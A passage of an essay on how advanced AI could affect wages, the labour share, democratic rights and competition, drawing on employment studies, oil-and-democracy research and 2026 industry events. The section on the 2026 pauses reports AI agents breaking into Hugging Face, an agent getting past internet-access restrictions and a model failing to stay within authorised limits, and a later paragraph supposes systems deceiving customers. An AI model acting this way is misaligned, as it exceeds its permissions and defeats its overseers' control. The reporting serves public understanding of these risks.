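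This objection assumes that the companies won't fully reach their goal, since a machine that outperforms people at everything would also outperform the nurse. That assumption may hold for a long time. But the remaining tasks would protect only the people who can do them, and the high pay for those tasks gives AI companies a strong reason to automate them next.

Customers may also want a human simply because they value dealing with one. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive much better machines, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. Most parents wouldn't, but people often go to a concert or a wedding because of who is there, and more computing cannot supply that. His model excludes such cases by assuming that enough computing can make up for any shortcoming.

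If that assumption is wrong, the cost of machines no longer caps wages in this kind of work. If everyone spent a tenth of their income on things they want a person to do, workers would receive at least a tenth of all income, and their pay would rise as the economy grew. The labour share would be small by today's standards but would not approach zero. A tenth of a very large economy could support a lot of people, provided customers kept spending that fraction as they got richer and did not spend it all on a few famous performers.

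Finally, the law could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would let automation run freely until year 14 and then hold it back, so that wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced.

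They also see two reasons why reserved jobs might not last. Human judges would be hard to defend if machines became clearly fairer. If robots became indistinguishable from people, customers could not tell whether they were getting the human service they paid for. A reserved job also lasts only as long as lawmakers keep it reserved, so the worker's living would depend on her political influence rather than the value of her work.

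### Jobs and pay so far

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026 at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and compared workers of different ages.

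The sample shows no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups while growing by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

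The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people; dismissals did not rise. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rose. Base pay grew at about the same rate in exposed and unexposed jobs, but the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

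Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the shortfall in the most exposed group falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. That could mean that something else hurt graduates, or that AI is best at what universities teach. In a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Over the same period, it was 13 points in the payroll sample, which includes few small firms.

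Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Fortune reports that entry-level hiring fell by 14 to 29 per cent in these countries while senior hiring rose by 5 to 21 per cent. The jobs that people can do from home are mostly the jobs that AI can help with, so the effects of remote work and AI are easy to confuse. Working from home also makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff.

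Taken separately, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors.

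Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted less hiring of young people. The gap also appears in jobs that nobody can do from home. They think the results probably disagree because their data comes from payrolls and the other study's comes from online profiles and advertisements. The two studies also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by role.

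The timing of the fall in junior hiring poses problems both for those who blame AI and for those who don't. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT appeared, which makes him suspect remote work. But part of the early fall in occupations exposed to AI reversed a pandemic boom. By November 2022 these occupations were back to roughly where they had been before the boom, relative to others, yet young workers in them kept losing ground for more than three years. If the end of the boom were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped.

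Other researchers also doubt that AI is to blame. Joshua Mask's working paper found no consistent harm to new workers in exposed occupations, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are much more exposed to AI. This is good evidence that the job market is weak overall, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect from AI, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap in occupations that employ few graduates. Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that recent graduates were already losing their advantage in the 2010s, and that only 3.7 per cent of firms reported using AI in September 2023. AI can hardly explain why that trend began, though it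 may have made it worse since.

If remote work is the cause, firms can respond by training and supervising beginners better. Lambert and Schindler find this encouraging, but they stress that their results do not rule out large effects of AI on work. Whatever the cause, people who never get a first job cannot become experienced workers, whose jobs have been the safest so far.

These studies can't show what people would earn if machines did everything better than humans, because today's machines don't, and many firms barely use them. In Korinek and Suh's model, employment and pay also stay steady in the years before a collapse, so steady figures now are not evidence against a later one. They do suggest that AI has not already made most workers unnecessary.

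The labour share would give an earlier warning than wages. In figures calculated from Korinek and Suh's equation, it falls from 91 to 65 per cent while pay is still rising. If the labour share fell over a long period to well below the usual American level of about 60 per cent, and fell fastest in the industries that automate most, that would be a reason to worry even if pay were still rising.

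## Whether governments serve people they do not depend on

If labour's share of income fell, governments could rely less on taxing what people earn and spend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. If this is right, people could then lose political rights as well as wages, and a state payment that replaced the wages might not last.

### What the claim says

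Part of the claim is that governments first granted the vote, schools and fair courts because they needed willing workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The argument about AI also assumes that a government that stops needing people will eventually take their rights away or let those rights weaken. Even if rights began as a bargain over taxes, they could last for other reasons, such as habit, law and voters' power to remove from office anyone who threatens them.

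Suppose two countries are alike in wealth, laws and history, and one government comes to depend less on its people. If governments serve people because they depend on them, that country should later have weaker political rights than the other. Evidence against this claim would include governments that treated people as well as before after they stopped needing them, and groups that won rights without having anything the government needed.

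The Gulf monarchies show that people do not gain rights just because a country needs them. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and the economy would stop without them. They cannot vote, and the government can deport them if they strike. Citizens, whose work matters much less to the economy, get generous benefits and well-paid public jobs. The claim that governments serve the people they depend on is more plausible if it refers to people who can withhold something the government cannot easily get elsewhere. Migrant builders have little power to do that if employers can replace them within a month.

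### Oil and democracy

Oil is the closest thing to a test, because it can give a government a large income while employing few people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each political system from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP. He estimated how oil affected the score five years later, controlling for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score.

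A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports came to about 45 per cent of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. That fits the claim, since farming employs more people for the same export income and most of the money goes to private sellers instead of the state. New oil also lowered scores more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

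Ross also tested possible explanations for this effect. If oil states are less democratic because they do not need taxes, the effect of oil should shrink once he accounts for the share of their revenue that comes from ordinary taxes. It shrank by 17 per cent. Accounting for government spending, which can buy support, reduced it by 7 per cent, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. The measures are crude, so the true figures may be higher, but most of the link between oil and autocracy remained unexplained. The effect of taxes also faded when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one year earlier. These results give only modest support to the idea that people win a say in government by paying taxes.

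Comparisons between countries can also mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country with itself over time.

### A curse that may have begun around 1980

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this kind of comparison to make a much larger challenge. They collected data on up to 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and looked at how each country's democracy score changed as its oil income changed. In their main estimate, higher oil income was associated with more democracy. They also looked separately at each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource wealth rose, democracy seemed to fall in 8 of them and rise in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

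Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data. Ross was defending his own earlier claim, but the objections are good ones. One is that the 53 countries were not compared with any others, so oil could still have slowed democratization even in countries that became more democratic. Oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further towards democracy. After 1980, autocracies without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500, the difference was fivefold.

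They also point out that for most of those two centuries countries produced little oil, and governments got little of the money from it. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies took most of the profits in developing countries until governments nationalised the industry, mainly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross therefore still compared each country with its own past, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found clear evidence of harm after that point but no strong evidence before it.

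The size of the effect depends heavily on the year Andersen and Ross choose for the change. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person, a typical difference in their data, lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points, close to what Ross found in 2001 for a typical difference in oil exports. Even with the 1984 date, oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in oil producers' scores. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low, because the figures average autocracies with democracies, where oil may have no effect. They also admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

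In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark examined autocracies and democracies separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They classified each country in each year as a democracy or an autocracy, rather than scoring how democratic it was. The more an autocracy depended on oil and other resources, the less likely it was to become a democracy, and the effect built up over time. In existing democracies, dependence on resources had no appreciable effect on whether democracy survived.

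This would explain much of the disagreement, because oil could keep dictators in power without bringing down elected governments. In a review of the research, Ross (2015) also finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, are less sure and think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier.

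The reassuring result for democracies is also less certain than it looks, because Wiens and colleagues' data contain only 72 cases of a democracy turning into an autocracy, and few democracies have ever depended mainly on oil. Venezuela did for four decades, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

Oil money can also weaken voters' control over government without ending elections. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studies Brazil, where the rules divide offshore oil royalties among municipalities almost at random. Where institutions were weak, the extra money helped incumbents win re-election, probably because they used it to buy support.

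### Why Norway kept its democracy

People who doubt that oil must damage democracy usually mention Norway. Wiens and colleagues list it with Canada, Britain and the United States as countries that had fought for and won strong institutions before they found huge oil reserves. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, and all men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. Oil companies found Norway's first large field in 1969. By then, voters, courts and newspapers could watch what the government did with the money. Existing democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before any income from AI arrived.

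But Norway's government never stopped depending on its citizens. In Ross's figures for 1995, fuel exports were 13 per cent of GDP in Norway, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait. Most Norwegians worked in other industries and paid substantial taxes. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can receive a large income from oil and keep its institutions, but it provides little evidence about a country where people's work contributes almost nothing.

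An oil-dependent country may not need strong institutions to become a stable democracy. Timor-Leste, one of the world's most oil-dependent countries, became one without having good institutions first. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that a huge oil discovery has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, though production began only in 2019. *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti) also finds that the effect of oil differs between countries. An average over all oil states is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any one of them.

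### Armies, schools and the vote

Oil studies offer little evidence about governments' need for soldiers, so the history of conscription is more useful here. Britain and the United States both seem to have extended the vote as a reward for military service. In 1918, two years after introducing conscription, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19. It also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was still drafting men too young to vote.

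Other cases do not fit the claim well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was not fighting a major war and had no plans to conscript them. Britain's 1918 law still denied the vote to women under 30, including many who had made shells for the army. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but much of the South kept them from voting until 1965. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without giving its soldiers a real choice of government. Military service probably helped groups that were already demanding the vote, but it did not guarantee them the vote, and some groups won the vote without it.

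The end of conscription matters more for the argument about AI. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States in 1973, and much of western Europe after the Cold War. None of these countries took the vote back from young men. Rights can therefore outlast a need that helped create them, in some cases by more than half a century. However, these governments still needed the same men as workers and taxpayers, so they had lost only one of several reasons to respect their rights.

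Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education about two generations before the countries became democracies. They also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who studied schooling in 109 countries over two centuries and found that states usually took control of primary schooling long before they became democratic, on average by almost a century. Most governments therefore did not need pressure from voters to send children to school.

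Paglayan argues that rulers often expanded schooling after civil wars and uprisings to teach children to obey. If so, they were acting more from fear of the population than from the need for its skills that the argument about AI relies on. In that case, a ruler who can keep order with automated surveillance may not bother with schools. People also had schooling for generations without the vote, so even a government with good reasons to invest in its people may not give them a say.

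### People with little leverage

Many pensioners and disabled people do no paid work, and few would be much use to an army. Pensioners still do fairly well in most democracies, partly because they vote and partly because a government that abolished pensions would also anger their children, whose work it needs.

Disabled people have had to fight harder. In 1977, more than 100 disabled Americans occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the government issued rules to enforce a 1973 ban on discrimination. They could not have shut down an industry, but they had allies. The Black Panthers brought them meals, a machinists' union helped their delegation in Washington, and politicians held a hearing inside the building. These allies did not need disabled people for anything, so they seem to have acted mostly from conviction.

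Nazi Germany shows what can happen when such allies are too weak. After describing disabled people in its propaganda as a burden on everyone else, the government began murdering them in institutions in 1939. By August 1941 it had killed about 70,000 in gas chambers. It formally stopped that programme that month after protests by relatives and clergy, whose cooperation it wanted during the war, but it went on killing disabled people less openly.

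Governments sometimes serve people they don't need, such as pensioners and disabled people, so it isn't strictly true that they serve only those they depend on. But these groups have relied partly on relatives, unions and other voters whom the government did need. If AI replaced nearly everyone's work, most of these allies would lose that leverage at the same time. The vote, the law and people's sympathy for one another might still be enough to keep governments serving them, but pensioners and disabled people have never had to rely on those alone.

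### How a state that lives on AI would differ

A rich democracy that came to depend on income from AI would start from a better position than most oil states. It would already have democratic institutions, and in Ross's estimates new oil did much less harm in richer countries. But wealth may protect democracy partly because of how countries usually get rich. Ross discusses the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that development produces educated workers whose specialized skills give them bargaining power against elites. Inglehart added that if getting rich were enough, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. AI could make a country rich while removing workers' bargaining power.

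The effect would also depend on who got the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect autocrats only when governments took the profits from foreign companies. AI profits would go first to AI companies, and a government funded by taxes on a handful of them would depend on those companies instead of its citizens. In the theory that Wiens and colleagues use, rulers accept limits on their power in return for revenue from people who could otherwise hide their wealth or move it abroad. This is one explanation of how parliaments gained power over kings. In an AI economy, the people with that bargaining power would be the owners of data centres, who can build the next one in another country.

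The biggest difference is that governments could automate enforcement and administration, which no oil state has been able to do. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have larger ones, and those forces still consisted of people. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on the military. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of the exports that paid for it, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and his government fell. If machines had run the oilfields and done most of the soldiers' work, few workers could have gone on strike and few soldiers could have deserted.

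Kulveit and colleagues point out that even collecting taxes depends on most people paying willingly, because no government can force everyone. Automated policing and tax collection would make that willingness less important and leave fewer officials who might refuse an unlawful order.

Legislators could instead require the systems to refuse such orders, which would also make a deliberate seizure of power harder. A system that cannot be frightened or bribed might protect a constitution better than a human official. But somebody has to be able to update the systems, and a government that wanted more obedience would try to control whoever did. Legislators would have the best chance of settling this while the government still relied on human officials.

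The oil studies are more directly discouraging for people who already live under autocracies. If AI income affects autocracies the way oil income does, their rulers will face less pressure to share power, and automated enforcement would help the rulers resist any that remains.

### Whether a universal income would last

Suppose AI has taken over nearly all work, and a democratic government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a monthly income. The recipients cannot strike, because they have no jobs, and they have hardly any taxes to withhold. But they can vote, and since almost every voter receives the payment, a party that proposed to abolish it would probably lose. The payment would also become easier to afford as the economy grew. If it cost 30 per cent of national income at first and kept the same purchasing power, it would cost 3 per cent once the economy had grown tenfold.

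A government can let a payment shrink without abolishing it. Britain stopped raising its basic state pension in line with earnings in 1980, and for most of the next three decades raised it mainly in line with prices. The pension fell far behind wages, even though pensioners voted in large numbers throughout. Iran began paying most of its people a fixed monthly sum at the end of 2010, then left the amount unchanged for years while inflation wiped out most of its value. Even in Alaska, where adult recipients can vote, the governor cut the oil dividend in 2016.

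If the economy grew fast, a payment that only kept up with prices would fall behind average income much sooner. At 18 per cent growth a year, which the economy eventually reaches in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the payment would halve relative to average income about every four years. After 20 years, that ratio would be less than 4 per cent of what it was at the start. Recipients could still buy everything they bought at the start, so this would be only relative disempowerment, unless the prices of necessities rose faster than the government's price index.

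Where votes do not count, the payment would be less secure. In early 2011, after uprisings had toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new benefits. The government did not need its citizens' taxes, and they could not vote it out, but it had reason to fear a revolt. A government that could stop any revolt with automated policing would not have that reason to pay. It could also threaten to stop paying anyone who protested, a severe punishment for people with no other income.

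A universal income could therefore last a long time in a democracy, but only if elections still decided who governed and the government still obeyed the law. Recipients would be safer if the law set the payment as a fixed share of national income, because politicians would then have to vote openly to reduce it. Later legislatures could still repeal that law. Such a guarantee would be easier to win while people can still strike than once their work is no longer needed.

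## Whether competition leaves room to hold back

Laws that guaranteed people an income, or reserved some decisions for them, would have to survive competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and countries that put human interests first to lose ground to those that don't, whatever the people in charge intend. If they are right, Altman's rejection of full automation and Suleyman's promise to support human roles won't help much. The events of 2026 are a first test, because several AI companies held back that year while also working to shape the rules that might restrict them.

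### What customers pay for

An AI company can sell an employer a tool for its staff or a substitute for them. Suppose an accountant costs her firm $80,000 a year. Software that makes her 10 per cent more productive is worth roughly $8,000 a year to the firm, while software that does her whole job as well as she does is worth up to $80,000. Competition among AI companies would push both prices down, but the substitute's higher maximum price gives them a reason to aim for it even if they advertise the tool.

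Business customers already tend to hand over whole tasks to AI. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index classified 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on its consumer app. This figure does not measure how many people these customers replace, because a firm that automates tasks may still keep all its staff.

The industry also has to earn back what it invests. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 per cent return, one year's spending has to bring in about $190 billion a year, on top of the cost of electricity and staff. If the companies spend as much every year, they will need about $960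 billion a year by the fifth year.

That is only about 1.6 per cent of the $60 trillion that Mechanize estimates the world's workers earn. Tools that made workers a few per cent more productive could bring in that much if customers spent a good part of the gain on them. The investment therefore forces the industry to sell a great deal quickly, which makes a long pause expensive, but it doesn't force the industry to replace people.

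### Who could tell a company to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both have structures intended to limit investors' control. Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security.

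These rules allow directors to hold back but rarely require them to. The law lets directors decide how to weigh competing interests, and a worker or customer who thinks they have done it badly cannot sue. The foundation's power to dismiss people may also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 the non-profit's board fired Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

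Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company but can appoint a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Meta has no comparable body, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so investors could not dismiss him for slowing down or for refusing to slow down.

Such arrangements determine who has the authority to hold back, but they don't reduce the financial cost of doing so. If OpenAI's directors stopped development for a year, the company would still need investors to cover its expenses. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Few investors would buy in at that valuation if the company planned to pause development.

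### How a small advantage accumulates

Competition can push human judgement aside without anybody wanting that result. Suppose two investment funds start with equal capital. One leaves every decision to AI systems and grows at 10 per cent a year. The other has people approve each important decision, which slows it down, and grows at 8 per cent. After 50 years the delegated fund is 117 times its original size and the supervised fund is 47 times its original size, so the supervised fund holds about 28.5 per cent of the total. After *t* years its share is

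1 / (1 + (1.10/1.08)ᵗ)

The growth rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured what human approval costs across a whole business. The outcome is very sensitive to them and to a few other assumptions:

| Assumption | Share under human approval after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Growth of 10% with delegation, 8% with approval | 28.5% |
| The same rates, and owners move 2% of the supervised fund to the other each year | 9% |
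| Growth of 30% with delegation, 20% with approval | 2% |
| Growth of 10% and 8%, but the delegated fund loses a fifth of its capital every decade | 55% |
| The law requires approval of everyone | 100% |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because investors tend to follow higher returns. But requiring approval can also prevent losses that would outweigh the slower growth. If the supervised fund grows 8 per cent a year and its rival grows 10 per cent, the supervised fund keeps up if it avoids errors that cost its rival about 17 per cent of its capital every decade. A fund that lost everything to one bad decision could no longer compete.

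Having people approve an AI system's decisions is profitable only if the system's owner bears the losses from its errors. If the system wins contracts by deceiving customers who never find out, the owner keeps the profit, and competition rewards the deception. Courts can change that by making owners liable for what their systems do. Human approval may also become unprofitable once supervisors cause more errors than they catch.

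A law that requires every fund to get human approval removes the competitive disadvantage. Both funds then grow at 8 per cent and each keeps half of the total. After 50 years, the total is 43 per cent smaller than it would be without the law, though still 47 times its starting value. The law has to reach everyone, because a fund that secretly delegated would grow two percentage points a year faster, and a country that imposed the rule alone would be in the same position as the supervised fund.

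Even the delegated fund still belongs to people, who may be able to resume making its decisions. The example shows how people could lose direct control over most capital while owning all of it. They would lose their influence only if they could no longer use their ownership to change how the capital is used, and Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether that would happen.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

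In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the kind of promise that this example suggests is hard to keep. Its earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy that took effect on 24 February dropped that pledge, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

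A company that is well ahead of its rivals can pause and still be first when it resumes, but one that is level with them falls behind if it pauses. The new policy therefore allows for a pause mainly when pausing would set the company back least. Anthropic's leaders still believed in the danger when the policy changed, since Amodei had published "The Adolescence of Technology" only a month earlier, so the change is good evidence that incentives can override intentions.

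The decision is still defensible. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies carried on, the most capable systems would come from those companies, and the world might be no safer. The trustees may have accepted this reasoning. But every leading company can reason the same way about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

### Lobbying and elections

AI companies also try to influence the rules that would bind them. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026. That was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The amounts the companies declared add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD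 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company.

The companies failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. They also have different aims, and some favour more oversight. Infobae notes that OpenAI's lobbyists discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Competition law makes rivals wary of discussing their plans with each other, so such protection could make joint restraint a little easier, but it would not by itself let them agree to slow down.

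Much more money went into the midterm elections of November 2026, through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws, and Public First wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the two networks:

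| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a lower total of $79 million from a tracker covering 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that the money isn't used in elections.

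Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates were almost certain to win anyway. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Bores lost a Democratic primary even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

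Many voters had turned against the industry. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with part of that success. The size of that part is unclear, because Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe a national swing that helped Democrats win in places they rarely do. Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

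But the industry doesn't need to win elections to prevent new laws. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the vote that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A determined opponent can therefore block a law more easily than its supporters can pass it.

Public First's spending supports AI regulation. It contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Competition can lead AI companies to oppose regulation, but it can also give a company that wants to be careful a commercial reason to support it, because a law would impose the same costs on its rivals.

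### The pauses

OpenAI held back several times in 2026. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent got past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

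Anthropic described similar steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It took these steps six months after abandoning its promise to pause, so dropping the promise did not rule out pausing.

Sanders' office said in September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their statements about pausing, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). That criticism is too harsh, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. But most of the pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run, and Anthropic released a new model the day after it described its own pause.

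The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or a new law, so carrying on might have hurt them more than pausing. The pauses therefore show that competition leaves room for restraint when a company's own failures make recklessness bad for business. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop to protect people outside it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Employees of AI companies also called for restraint in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

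Anthropic committed to only one of Amodei's steps, admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Admitting evaluators burdens a company much less than slowing down, and each company can do it without waiting for the others. Slowing down makes commercial sense only if rivals do the same, and Zuckerberg suggested three days later that the industry didn't need to. Altman's and Musk's agreement still matters, because a company that would slow down if the others did is easier to bring into a deal than one that wants to race. A government could guarantee to each company that the others would slow down too.

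### What governments have done

Governments had taken or proposed these steps by early December 2026:

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards | Voluntary; six companies signed in September, with deadlines in December and January |
| US–China dialogue | Talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Announced in September; next exchange due by November |
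| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety duties for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development | Proposed in September; not law |

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December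 to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. They will only "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January.

A voluntary agreement can still help companies that want to be careful, since each can see whether the others have hired an auditor. It doesn't help much if one company decides that audits take too much time, because the others can't make it comply.

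The American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue on 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. A channel for reporting incidents could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the other. But it doesn't limit what either country builds, so each still has reason to fear falling behind. American supporters of light regulation rely heavily on that fear. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that in February a spokesman for Leading the Future said its goal was a national framework that supports American jobs while winning the race against China.

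Each state law applies to every large developer that does business in the state, wherever the developer is based, so complying puts no company at a disadvantage there. The laws mostly require companies to plan for severe harms and disclose what goes wrong. A developer could obey them and still build a system that outperforms people at everything.

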